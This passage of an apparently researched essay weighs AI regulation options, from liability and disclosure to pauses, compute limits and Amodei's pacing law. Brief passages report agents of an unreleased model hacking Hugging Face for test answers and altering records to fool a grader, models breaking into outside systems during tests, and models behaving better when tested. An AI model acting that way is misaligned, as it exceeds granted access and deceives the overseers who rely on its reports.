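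Kokotajlo thinks a pause would be harder to capture than subtler rules, because there are fewer details for lobbyists to adjust. He fears a selective pause that exempts the leading companies, and says he left OpenAI partly because he saw policy heading that way. But even a general halt could help the leading companies. MIRI would let people keep using existing models while banning new ones of similar size, so the companies that already own the best models would face no new competitors. They would also lose the growth their investors are paying for, which is probably why few companies lobby for a halt. Kokotajlo doubts a pause will happen at all, because he thinks the companies are too powerful.

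Researchers can also leave the country. In another of 1a3orn's stories, a frightened US government closes the country's AI laboratories, and some researchers move to India and Australia. The US can't pressure either country because it needs their help against China. Within one to four years AI is as advanced as before, but it is being developed in countries that care less about safety.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that most innovation in an industry comes from one or a few cities, and that if regulation crushes such a centre, the industry usually doesn't rebuild it abroad. Russia and China approved covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research remained in the West. American prosecutors can also reach people overseas, as they did with FIFA football officials in Switzerland. AI may be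 harder to contain than other industries, because people can do the research remotely and send the finished product over the Internet.

MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without making others stop, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. MIRI and Cochrane therefore agree that an American halt alone would fail. Cochrane sees this as a reason not to slow down, while MIRI sees it as a reason for a treaty with export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, force. The economist Tyler Cowen also expects rivals to keep going. The Free Press summarised his March 2026 column as a warning that it is tempting for the government to put the brakes on AI, but that America's enemies won't do the same.

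The people most likely to break a rule may also be the most dangerous. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* gives the example of laser enrichment, a cheaper way to process uranium for reactors or bombs. If the United Nations banned it, General Electric and Hitachi would probably obey, but North Korea might not. *Regulation and AI Risk*, a survey of the older literature, reports a similar worry from 2015, that AI projects willing to evade the rules would move faster than those that obeyed them.

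Tabarrok thinks governments themselves would be the worst offenders. They regulated civilian nuclear power until it stagnated, while building enough warheads to threaten civilisation. He expects them to restrict commercial AI while racing to use AI in weapons, policing and propaganda. A reader replied that companies do most of the basic research, so slowing them would slow militaries too. That was a good point in 2024, but it would hold only until governments funded the research themselves.

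In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask for treaties that bar everyone, including governments and their militaries, from building superintelligence. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would each check the other side's facilities. These inspections would make the agreement much stronger than the biological weapons treaty that the Soviet Union broke, which had none. Still, the two governments most tempted to cheat would also lead the council in charge of it, and could loosen it together.

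### How long would a computing limit last?

Hanson's argument about falling costs can be tested against MIRI's draft, which limits any training run to 10²⁴ operations. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ operations to train with today's methods, 1,000 times the limit. As methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability, and eventually they could build the dangerous system without breaking the limit.

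| Yearly fall in the operations needed | 3-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training fits under the ceiling of 10²⁴ | 6.3 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| Training needs no report or approval (below 10²²) | 10.5 years | 5 years | 3.4 years |
| A good gaming computer could do it in a year | 11.5 years | 5.5 years | 3.7 years |

The last row assumes a computer that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the dangerous system initially needed only 10²⁶ operations, every figure would drop by one year at the tenfold rate and by about two years at the threefold rate.

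Hanson's tenfold rate measures the fall in the cost of answering questions, which also drops when chips get cheaper or companies compete on price. MIRI cites an estimate that the operations needed to train a model to a given ability fall threefold a year, so the first column is probably the best guide. At that rate, a fixed limit would last several years, but not the decades MIRI wants.

The limit of 16 unmonitored H100 chips would fail sooner. To keep the same margin of safety at the threefold rate, the authorities would have to lower the limit to about five chips after one year and about two after two years. Before the end of the third year, even one chip would be too many. At Hanson's rate, the authorities would reach that point in less than 15 months.

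MIRI acknowledges that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, so its treaty would also stop much research on AI methods. Past progress came from a huge, well-funded industry. AI Impacts expects progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talented people move elsewhere. If methods improved by only 30% a year, the ceiling in the example would last 26 years instead of six.

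One good idea could shorten that considerably. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the operations needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of progress at once. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less computing power from the start.

The ban on research also weakens the claim that a halt requires little judgement. Officials can count chips, but someone would have to decide which papers bring superintelligence closer and which merely improve a medical scanner. MIRI would have inspectors check that permitted training uses only approved methods, and would have governments interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. It calls restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but sees no alternative. Hanson's fear of an expanding agency seems best founded here, because the limits of the ban would be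 vague and officials would have a strong incentive to interpret them broadly.

### Chips, laptops and police

Yudkowsky and Soares think a ban would hardly change the relation between citizens and the state. Governments already restrict thousands of things, and they call restricting one more research programme "a drop in the bucket". Inspectors would look for large collections of specialised chips and could leave nearly everybody alone. They concede that people might do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years, but only if governments let chips and methods keep improving until then.

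Finding the chips would still be a large operation. MIRI expects intelligence agencies and police to combine sales records, compulsory reports, data on power use and surprise inspections. Owners would have to hand over existing chips as well as register new ones, because neither America nor China would believe the other had declared everything.

Matthew Barnett, a founder of Mechanize who disputes Yudkowsky's argument, thinks an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state eventually. He says he would accept one if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but says nobody has offered strong enough evidence. Nora Belrose, another critic of a pause, fears that the global government needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

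AI Impacts replies with the history of nuclear power. In the 45 years after 1978, America never both started and finished a new nuclear plant, because the regulator kept adding requirements. Someone told of this in 1978 might have predicted a war or a dictatorship, but the rest of the economy kept growing. In 1961 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted a World Authority with irresistible military power to prevent nuclear war, and the world has so far avoided one without such an authority. But if AI, unlike a reactor, becomes three times easier to build every year, a regulator who merely keeps adding requirements may not be enough.

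Most of AI Impacts' examples also lasted about 50 years, so they are weak evidence about whether a ban could last 1,000 years. AI Impacts doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary rules, because any institution has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping.

MIRI argues that continuing as we are is the greater threat to freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. One commenter on Tabarrok's essay, who had arguably lived under totalitarianism, supported a pause partly for this reason. Another said extinction would be better than a stagnant totalitarian world, and thought governments would probably choose a selective pause that let the powerful continue in secret.

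Both sides expect control to become more intrusive as AI gets cheaper. Anyone who thinks a ban is necessary should therefore want it early, while the police can look for warehouses full of chips instead of searching homes. MIRI adds that if developers have already trained a system that is dangerous to run, or that can automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, which suggests that such a system is no longer a remote possibility.

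### Will governments restrict AI anyway?

Barnett thinks many people who worry about AI also wrongly assume that governments will do nothing. He expects governments to regulate any frightening new technology by default, though often thoughtlessly. He has suggested that steadily accumulating rules might hold AI back for 50 years without a police state. If so, campaigners don't need to persuade governments to act, and should worry more about the quality of the rules and whether anyone will be able to remove them.

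Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that since 2022 many policymakers have embraced the idea that dismantling safety oversight will bring security by helping their country dominate AI. The House of Representatives, for example, voted to block state AI laws, although the Senate rejected the measure. This enthusiasm for deregulation casts some doubt on Barnett's forecast and on the hope that officials' natural caution will hold back superintelligence, because fear of a foreign rival can overcome the fear of blame that makes drug regulators slow.

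Barnett may still prove right if a serious accident frightens voters. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes preparing for that by avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's ability to regulate competently. This plan takes seriously Cochrane's complaint that regulators are ignorant, and tries to remedy their ignorance. But it works only if the need for regulation becomes clear in time. *Regulation and AI Risk* cites a 2012 warning by Goertzel and Pitt that governments may need an AI "Sputnik moment" before they act, and that human-level AI could then arrive before they finished negotiating a treaty.

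## Could measures short of a ban be enough?

Most people who want stricter rules for AI want something milder than the treaty Yudkowsky proposes. On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on the most capable systems. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief said the same week that there was "no path forward without regulation", but none of the three leaders asked for a ban.

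Governments have plenty of tools between doing nothing and prohibition. These are the main ones, from weakest to strongest:

| Tool | What it requires | Danger it suits best | Status for AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Companies pay the people they harm | Harm small enough to compensate | Ordinary law applies |
| Disclosure | Developers publish safety plans or report to an agency | Carelessness that outsiders could spot | Laws passed in California, New York and the EU |
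| Outside testing | Independent evaluators check models and safeguards | Dangers that a test can reveal | Voluntary in the US; EU officials can evaluate models |
| Staged release | Trusted users get a model first | Misuse, while defenders prepare | Case by case, at the US government's request |
| Licensing | Nobody trains, uses or sells a model without approval | Dangers an inspector can recognise in advance | No general system, though the EU can restrict sales |
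| Timed pause | Developers wait before taking the next step | Progress too fast for people to check | Voluntary delays only |
| Ban | Nobody builds systems beyond a certain point | A disaster that allows no second try | Not in force; a bill is before Congress |

### Lawsuits, published plans and auditors

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks liability already gives AI companies a strong reason to be careful. In a September post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they would face huge claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He added that they could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frightened them.

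The threat of a lawsuit deters harm only up to the amount a company can pay. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Dean Ball imagines that someone uses one of Anthropic's models to do $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was worth about $800 billion when he wrote, so the victims could not recover most of their losses. Suppose a precaution would cost the company $10 billion and cut the chance of such an attack by one percentage point. It would save society $50 billion on average but save the company's owners at most $8 billion, so they would lose money by taking it.

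Disclosure laws require companies to explain how they will handle the worst risks. According to Winter and Bullock, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act essentially require documents like those the leading companies were already writing voluntarily. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act asks for more, including a report on each model that sometimes goes to the regulator. Outsiders who read a bad plan can criticise it, but the company may still carry it out. Winter and Bullock note that it would probably have been legal for a company to release a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview without warning anyone.

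The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion, and losing the European market would probably hurt it more. But the Commission uses these powers on models that already exist, and developers don't need its approval to train new ones.

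The United States relies on a promise that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia made on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks: controls that monitor a model during training and use, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to form the team and hire the auditor, and until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards and have the board committee review compliance.

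The accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement sets up no common auditor or testing method. A good auditor could find faults that a company's own staff had missed, but if the company ignored the findings, nobody could use the accord to fine it or stop the model.

### Three weeks without Fable

The most forceful American action so far used export controls. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic then needed permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Fable or the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access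 to Claude Fable 5* calls the restriction the first known American use of export controls of its kind.

Officials worried that users could get around the safeguards limiting Fable's help with hacking. A company that CNN identified as Amazon had found a way to do so, though Anthropic considered the flaw narrow. On 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions. Anthropic had promised to deter security risks and work with officials on standards for later models. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), neither side explained what had changed technically.

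This was in effect prior approval, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked to "analyze and approve" the model. Officials took a leading AI system out of use within days, which weakens the argument that governments are always too slow. But they had published no standard for Anthropic to meet, so other companies couldn't tell what they would have to do. OpenAI then limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, but said such oversight shouldn't become the long-term default.

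An Economist editorial, reprinted in Mint, complained that the government seemed to be improvising its rules. It approved of testing new models and giving them first to trusted institutions, but wanted industry bodies to do the technical work under government supervision, as they do in finance and electric power. It opposed withholding a model permanently, arguing that Chinese models anyone can download were only months behind, and that if regulators held back several generations of AI, the few people with access would gain great power.

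Staged release helps protect against hacking because the owners of vulnerable software can use the delay to make repairs, but it does little about harm a model causes before release. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes how, during a test in July 2026, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a platform used by AI developers, to look for some of the test's answers. The article says the agents then altered the records of their activity to fool the automatic grader.

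### Would a drug regulator's methods work?

Sacks says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has always wanted "an FDA for AI". In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks predicts that models would wait in line like drivers at an American licensing office, and that China would win in the meantime. He points out that the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration take years to approve new products. AI companies release new models every few months, so a review that took years would amount to a ban.

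Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether the approach could work at all. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The power to refuse makes the testing better. A firm does more tests than it otherwise would, because the regulator is harder to satisfy than the firm's own managers. It also behaves well because it will be back with another drug. (An AI company that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead of everyone would care less about the regulator's goodwill.)

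Drug approval depends on the regulator knowing exactly what it is approving, who makes it, and where to look for most of the danger. A molecule stays the same after the trials, and the regulator can see that the trials took place. Researchers also have good ways to measure common harms, such as strain on the liver, and estimate how often they will happen. Aircraft meet most of these conditions too. A few large manufacturers build them, nobody can hide one for long, and investigators have studied a century of crashes.

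Carpenter and Ezell list four ways in which AI fits badly:

- It is hard to say what the product is. Developers keep adjusting a model and connecting it to new tools, and Winter and Bullock report that under the EU's AI Act it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.
- Nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong, let alone the odds.
- The harm can spread to people who never used the product.
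- One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third put it to use, so no single applicant controls the result.

Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms, a condition AI meets well because only a few firms can afford to build the most capable models. They don't reject approval for AI, and think that better tests and experience with milder rules could overcome some of the difficulties. The hardest to overcome is probably that an AI system, unlike a drug, might recognise that it is being tested and behave better until the test ends.

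An AI regulator would also have to step in earlier, before a company trained a powerful model or used it internally. Companies can test a drug on a few volunteers without endangering anyone else, but the models that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 did so during tests. Similarly, a company needs the FDA's permission before testing a new drug on people.

### One gate or many defences?

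In May 2026 Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI had so far been a normal technology in its effects on jobs, but he disagreed that its dangers were normal. He argued that AI models develop abilities even their makers don't expect, and that this justifies extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government measure extraordinary if it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal way of making laws. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. The June restriction on Fable had all three, because officials feared attacks that hadn't occurred, honest users lost access, and the order came in a private letter.

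Their main objection is practical. Nonproliferation, meaning keeping a dangerous ability from most people and groups, worked fairly well for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no comparable bottleneck for AI, since the basic methods are public and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that tried to keep an ability scarce would have to control downloadable models, then ordinary online access to capable ones, then perhaps the movement of researchers. A single discovery that made training cheaper could still make these controls ineffective.

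Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, which spreads defences across society. When worms began to spread over the Internet, companies paid people to report flaws, wrote safer browsers and learned to install repairs faster, and governments didn't restrict computers. Programs that find software flaws far better than any unaided human have been free to download for years, and defenders came to rely on them. For a time during this change, 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to cause similar trouble for hospitals, schools and power grids, and want public money to go into protecting them first.

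An example with invented numbers shows why it helps to have several defences instead of relying on one. If an attack has to get past five separate defences and each stops half of all attempts, about 3% succeed. A single defence that stops 95% of attempts is nearly as good, since 5% succeed. But if one of the five defences fails completely, still only about 6% of attacks succeed, whereas if the single defence fails, they all do.

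Thompson's point about unexpected abilities still has some force, because people build most defences against dangers they know about. If a new model turns out to be good at something nobody had prepared for, delaying its release by a few months could be very useful. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they regard testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time. So in practice they disagree with Thompson mainly about blocking a model for longer than that.

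They also understate the bottleneck that remains, since training the most capable models still takes thousands of specialised chips. They are right that an ability is hard to keep scarce once somebody has published a model that has it, but stopping anyone from training the next model is easier.

Resilience measures can also be compulsory. Narayanan and Kapoor want better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would block an attacker whether or not AI had helped. But screening would have to be compulsory to work, so DNA companies would face new restrictions instead of AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that American governments have been slow to do this kind of work, which requires legislation, money and coordination among many agencies. An order to one company is tempting because it is much simpler.

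### What if the attacker is the AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to Thompson is about people who misuse AI. Resilience suits that danger because human attackers have limited skill and patience, and the police may catch them after a failed attempt. It protects people less well against an engineered pandemic, and hardly at all against mirror bacteria.

The same defences would help at first against an AI system that escaped its developers' control. Such a system would need computers to run on and probably money, and better security would make both harder to steal. Better defences would have made the targets in the 2026 incidents safer, whether the intruder was a criminal or a model acting in error. Backups and a tested way to shut down data centres would also help people recover.

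The five defences in the example depend on attempts being rare and on the defences failing independently. A very capable system could break both assumptions. At 3% a try, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding within 22 tries, and thousands of copies of an AI system could make that many in an afternoon. If all five defences run on software with the same hidden flaw, an attacker who finds it gets past them all. Defenders will also increasingly use AI, and if they use copies of the system they are guarding against, those copies may share its flaws.

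So resilience is a good answer to weak systems that misbehave, which are also the ones people can learn from. It offers much less protection against the superintelligence Yudkowsky describes, which would by definition be better than its opponents at finding what they had overlooked. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such a system to arise. Anyone who does can't rely on their argument, but should still want most of the same defences.

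OpenAI's leaders have come to partly share this worry. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman as saying that even perfectly aligned AI may be uncontrollable if it is vastly beyond human understanding. They want to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, and to require companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

### Waiting to know more

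Ball thinks the greatest danger in regulating early is that the rules will stay in place. In his interview with Wiblin, he says lawmakers might guard against rogue AI when the real problem turns out to be a few companies with too much power. They might also set limits on computing power that soon go out of date, or eliminate the freely available models that could have limited those companies' power. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic harm, but he supported the milder SB 53 a year later, after new "reasoning" models had impressed him.

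He opposes AI regulation except to prevent catastrophic misuse, such as devastating cyberattacks. For that, he would have private bodies between the government and the AI companies oversee the companies' precautions. His reason is libertarian: security agencies won't ignore a model that someone could use as a weapon, and if nobody has defined their role beforehand, they may try to keep the best AI for themselves. The order against Fable looks like a small example of what he feared.

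Rules can be hard to reverse whether they impose regulation or block it. Winter and Bullock make an argument like Ball's about the ten-year bar on state AI laws that the Senate rejected. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it probably wouldn't have repealed the bar even if the bar had proved a mistake. A company also can't take back a model once it has published it for anyone to download.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to prioritise and speed up work on technologies that favour defenders, such as secure software and protection against airborne disease. He calls this d/acc, for "defensive acceleration". The aim is for the world to live with powerful AI without handing control of it to one government or company. The idea is similar to resilience and has the same weakness against a system that can outthink the defenders. Buterin seems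 to recognise this weakness. In 2025 he wrote that if he thought liability was not strong enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare now and regulate later. They would spend almost without limit on expert staff, testing, and protecting AI companies from spies. They argue that when so much is at stake, even a programme with a 95% chance of achieving nothing could be justified. They would also protect employees who report dangers, and let agencies update the definitions in AI law. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, but within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its best system.

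Critics might say that a government with more power to regulate will use it. Winter and Bullock leave new emergency powers off their list because they think the government misused existing ones against Anthropic in a contract dispute. Still, testing models and hiring experts gives officials much less opportunity for abuse than the power to seize a company's technology.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law with real force but rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely if they slow down enough.

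Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), though hostile, summarises Amodei's five principles in detail. Companies would assess the risks before training a new leading model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and officials could block its training as well as its release. Evaluators would work inside each company, as bank supervisors do in banks, with nearly the same access as employees. An agency would set safety requirements for each level of ability and stop companies that hadn't met them. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.

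The waiting period is the newest of these ideas. With a 90-day wait, at most about four generations of AI could follow one another in a year, each helping to build the next. If AI's ability doubled with each generation, the wait would keep the doublings from coming faster and faster, but ability could still grow sixteenfold each year.

Andrew Yoon of the AI safety group CivAI makes a similar objection in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He calls the proposed waits "too fast" and says nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The same article reports a deeper criticism from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who argue that nobody knows how to tell reliably which models will be dangerous, so companies might carry on as before with official approval.

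Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes most of the principles but doubts that the audits will constrain companies. The leading companies already test their models, and a company could probably satisfy a risk report without changing its behaviour. He adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators all the access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

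Amodei's law would also bind only American companies. Hot Air reports that a Chinese model released in November scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. If Chinese developers didn't wait, repeated delays could use up the American lead. Amodei would try to preserve it with tighter export controls on AI chips, while seeking cooperation with China on safety.

### Is he trying to shut out his competitors?

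Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Anthropic can afford audits that a start-up may not be able to. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that liability costs more for companies whose products do more, and complains that Amodei's September essay never mentioned liability. Amodei addressed it in November, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. He says that companies should stay liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have followed every safety rule, and that neither liability nor regulation is enough alone.

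The strength of the charge depends on which companies a law covers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would require the closest supervision only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of recent spending on AI, which would spare start-ups. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, amuse concedes this but worries that too few organisations will qualify as inspectors, which could work like a ban.

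Anthropic's draft bill looks more suspicious. According to a complaint that Hot Air reproduces, it would cover models trained with 10²⁵ operations, when the leading models now use about 10²⁷, so it could burden companies far behind the leaders. An innocent explanation is that computing needs are falling. MIRI cites a threefold fall each year, and at that rate a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about four years. Axios also notes that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and alter. The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it would slow whoever has the most capable model, which is often Anthropic.

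The American Conservative separately questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that some of its funding came from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. This is a good reason for the government to choose and pay the inspectors, as Amodei's plan would allow.

By contrast, Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, thinks Anthropic's lobbying shows that it wants as little oversight as possible, though he agrees with many of the proposals. The only federal bill the company had promoted would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that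 the draft left out some newer ideas and that the company would revise it. Congress may soon test whether Anthropic is sincere, since Democrats, whose leaders want an AI law, will take control of both houses in January (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that goes much further. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

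### What would change their minds?

People who favour milder measures usually accept that stronger ones could become necessary, so it matters what they would treat as a warning. Ball thinks new AI abilities were enough to justify a disclosure law, and that the prospect of catastrophic misuse justifies supervision. But he is sceptical that AI itself will threaten humanity, and doesn't say what a model would have to do to persuade him. Buterin has described the brake he would want, but his only test for using it is whether milder rules seem inadequate.

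In April 2026, Winter and Bullock wrote that they would accept substantial regulation once AI as important as the industrial revolution was imminent and serious dangers to the public were appearing. By the end of November, Bullock was calling for someone to write the strong federal bill that Amodei had described, so he seems to think preparation alone is no longer enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor would look at how well society is defending itself. If governments neglect resilience, they expect extraordinary restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective. On their view, an undefended hospital or an unscreened DNA order is a warning sign regardless of what the latest model can do.

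Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he also expects to support tougher rules if AI becomes more of a threat. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains how he would find out that he was wrong. Axios reported in November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought the companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed parts of the report. Anthropic has pushed back its releases and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.
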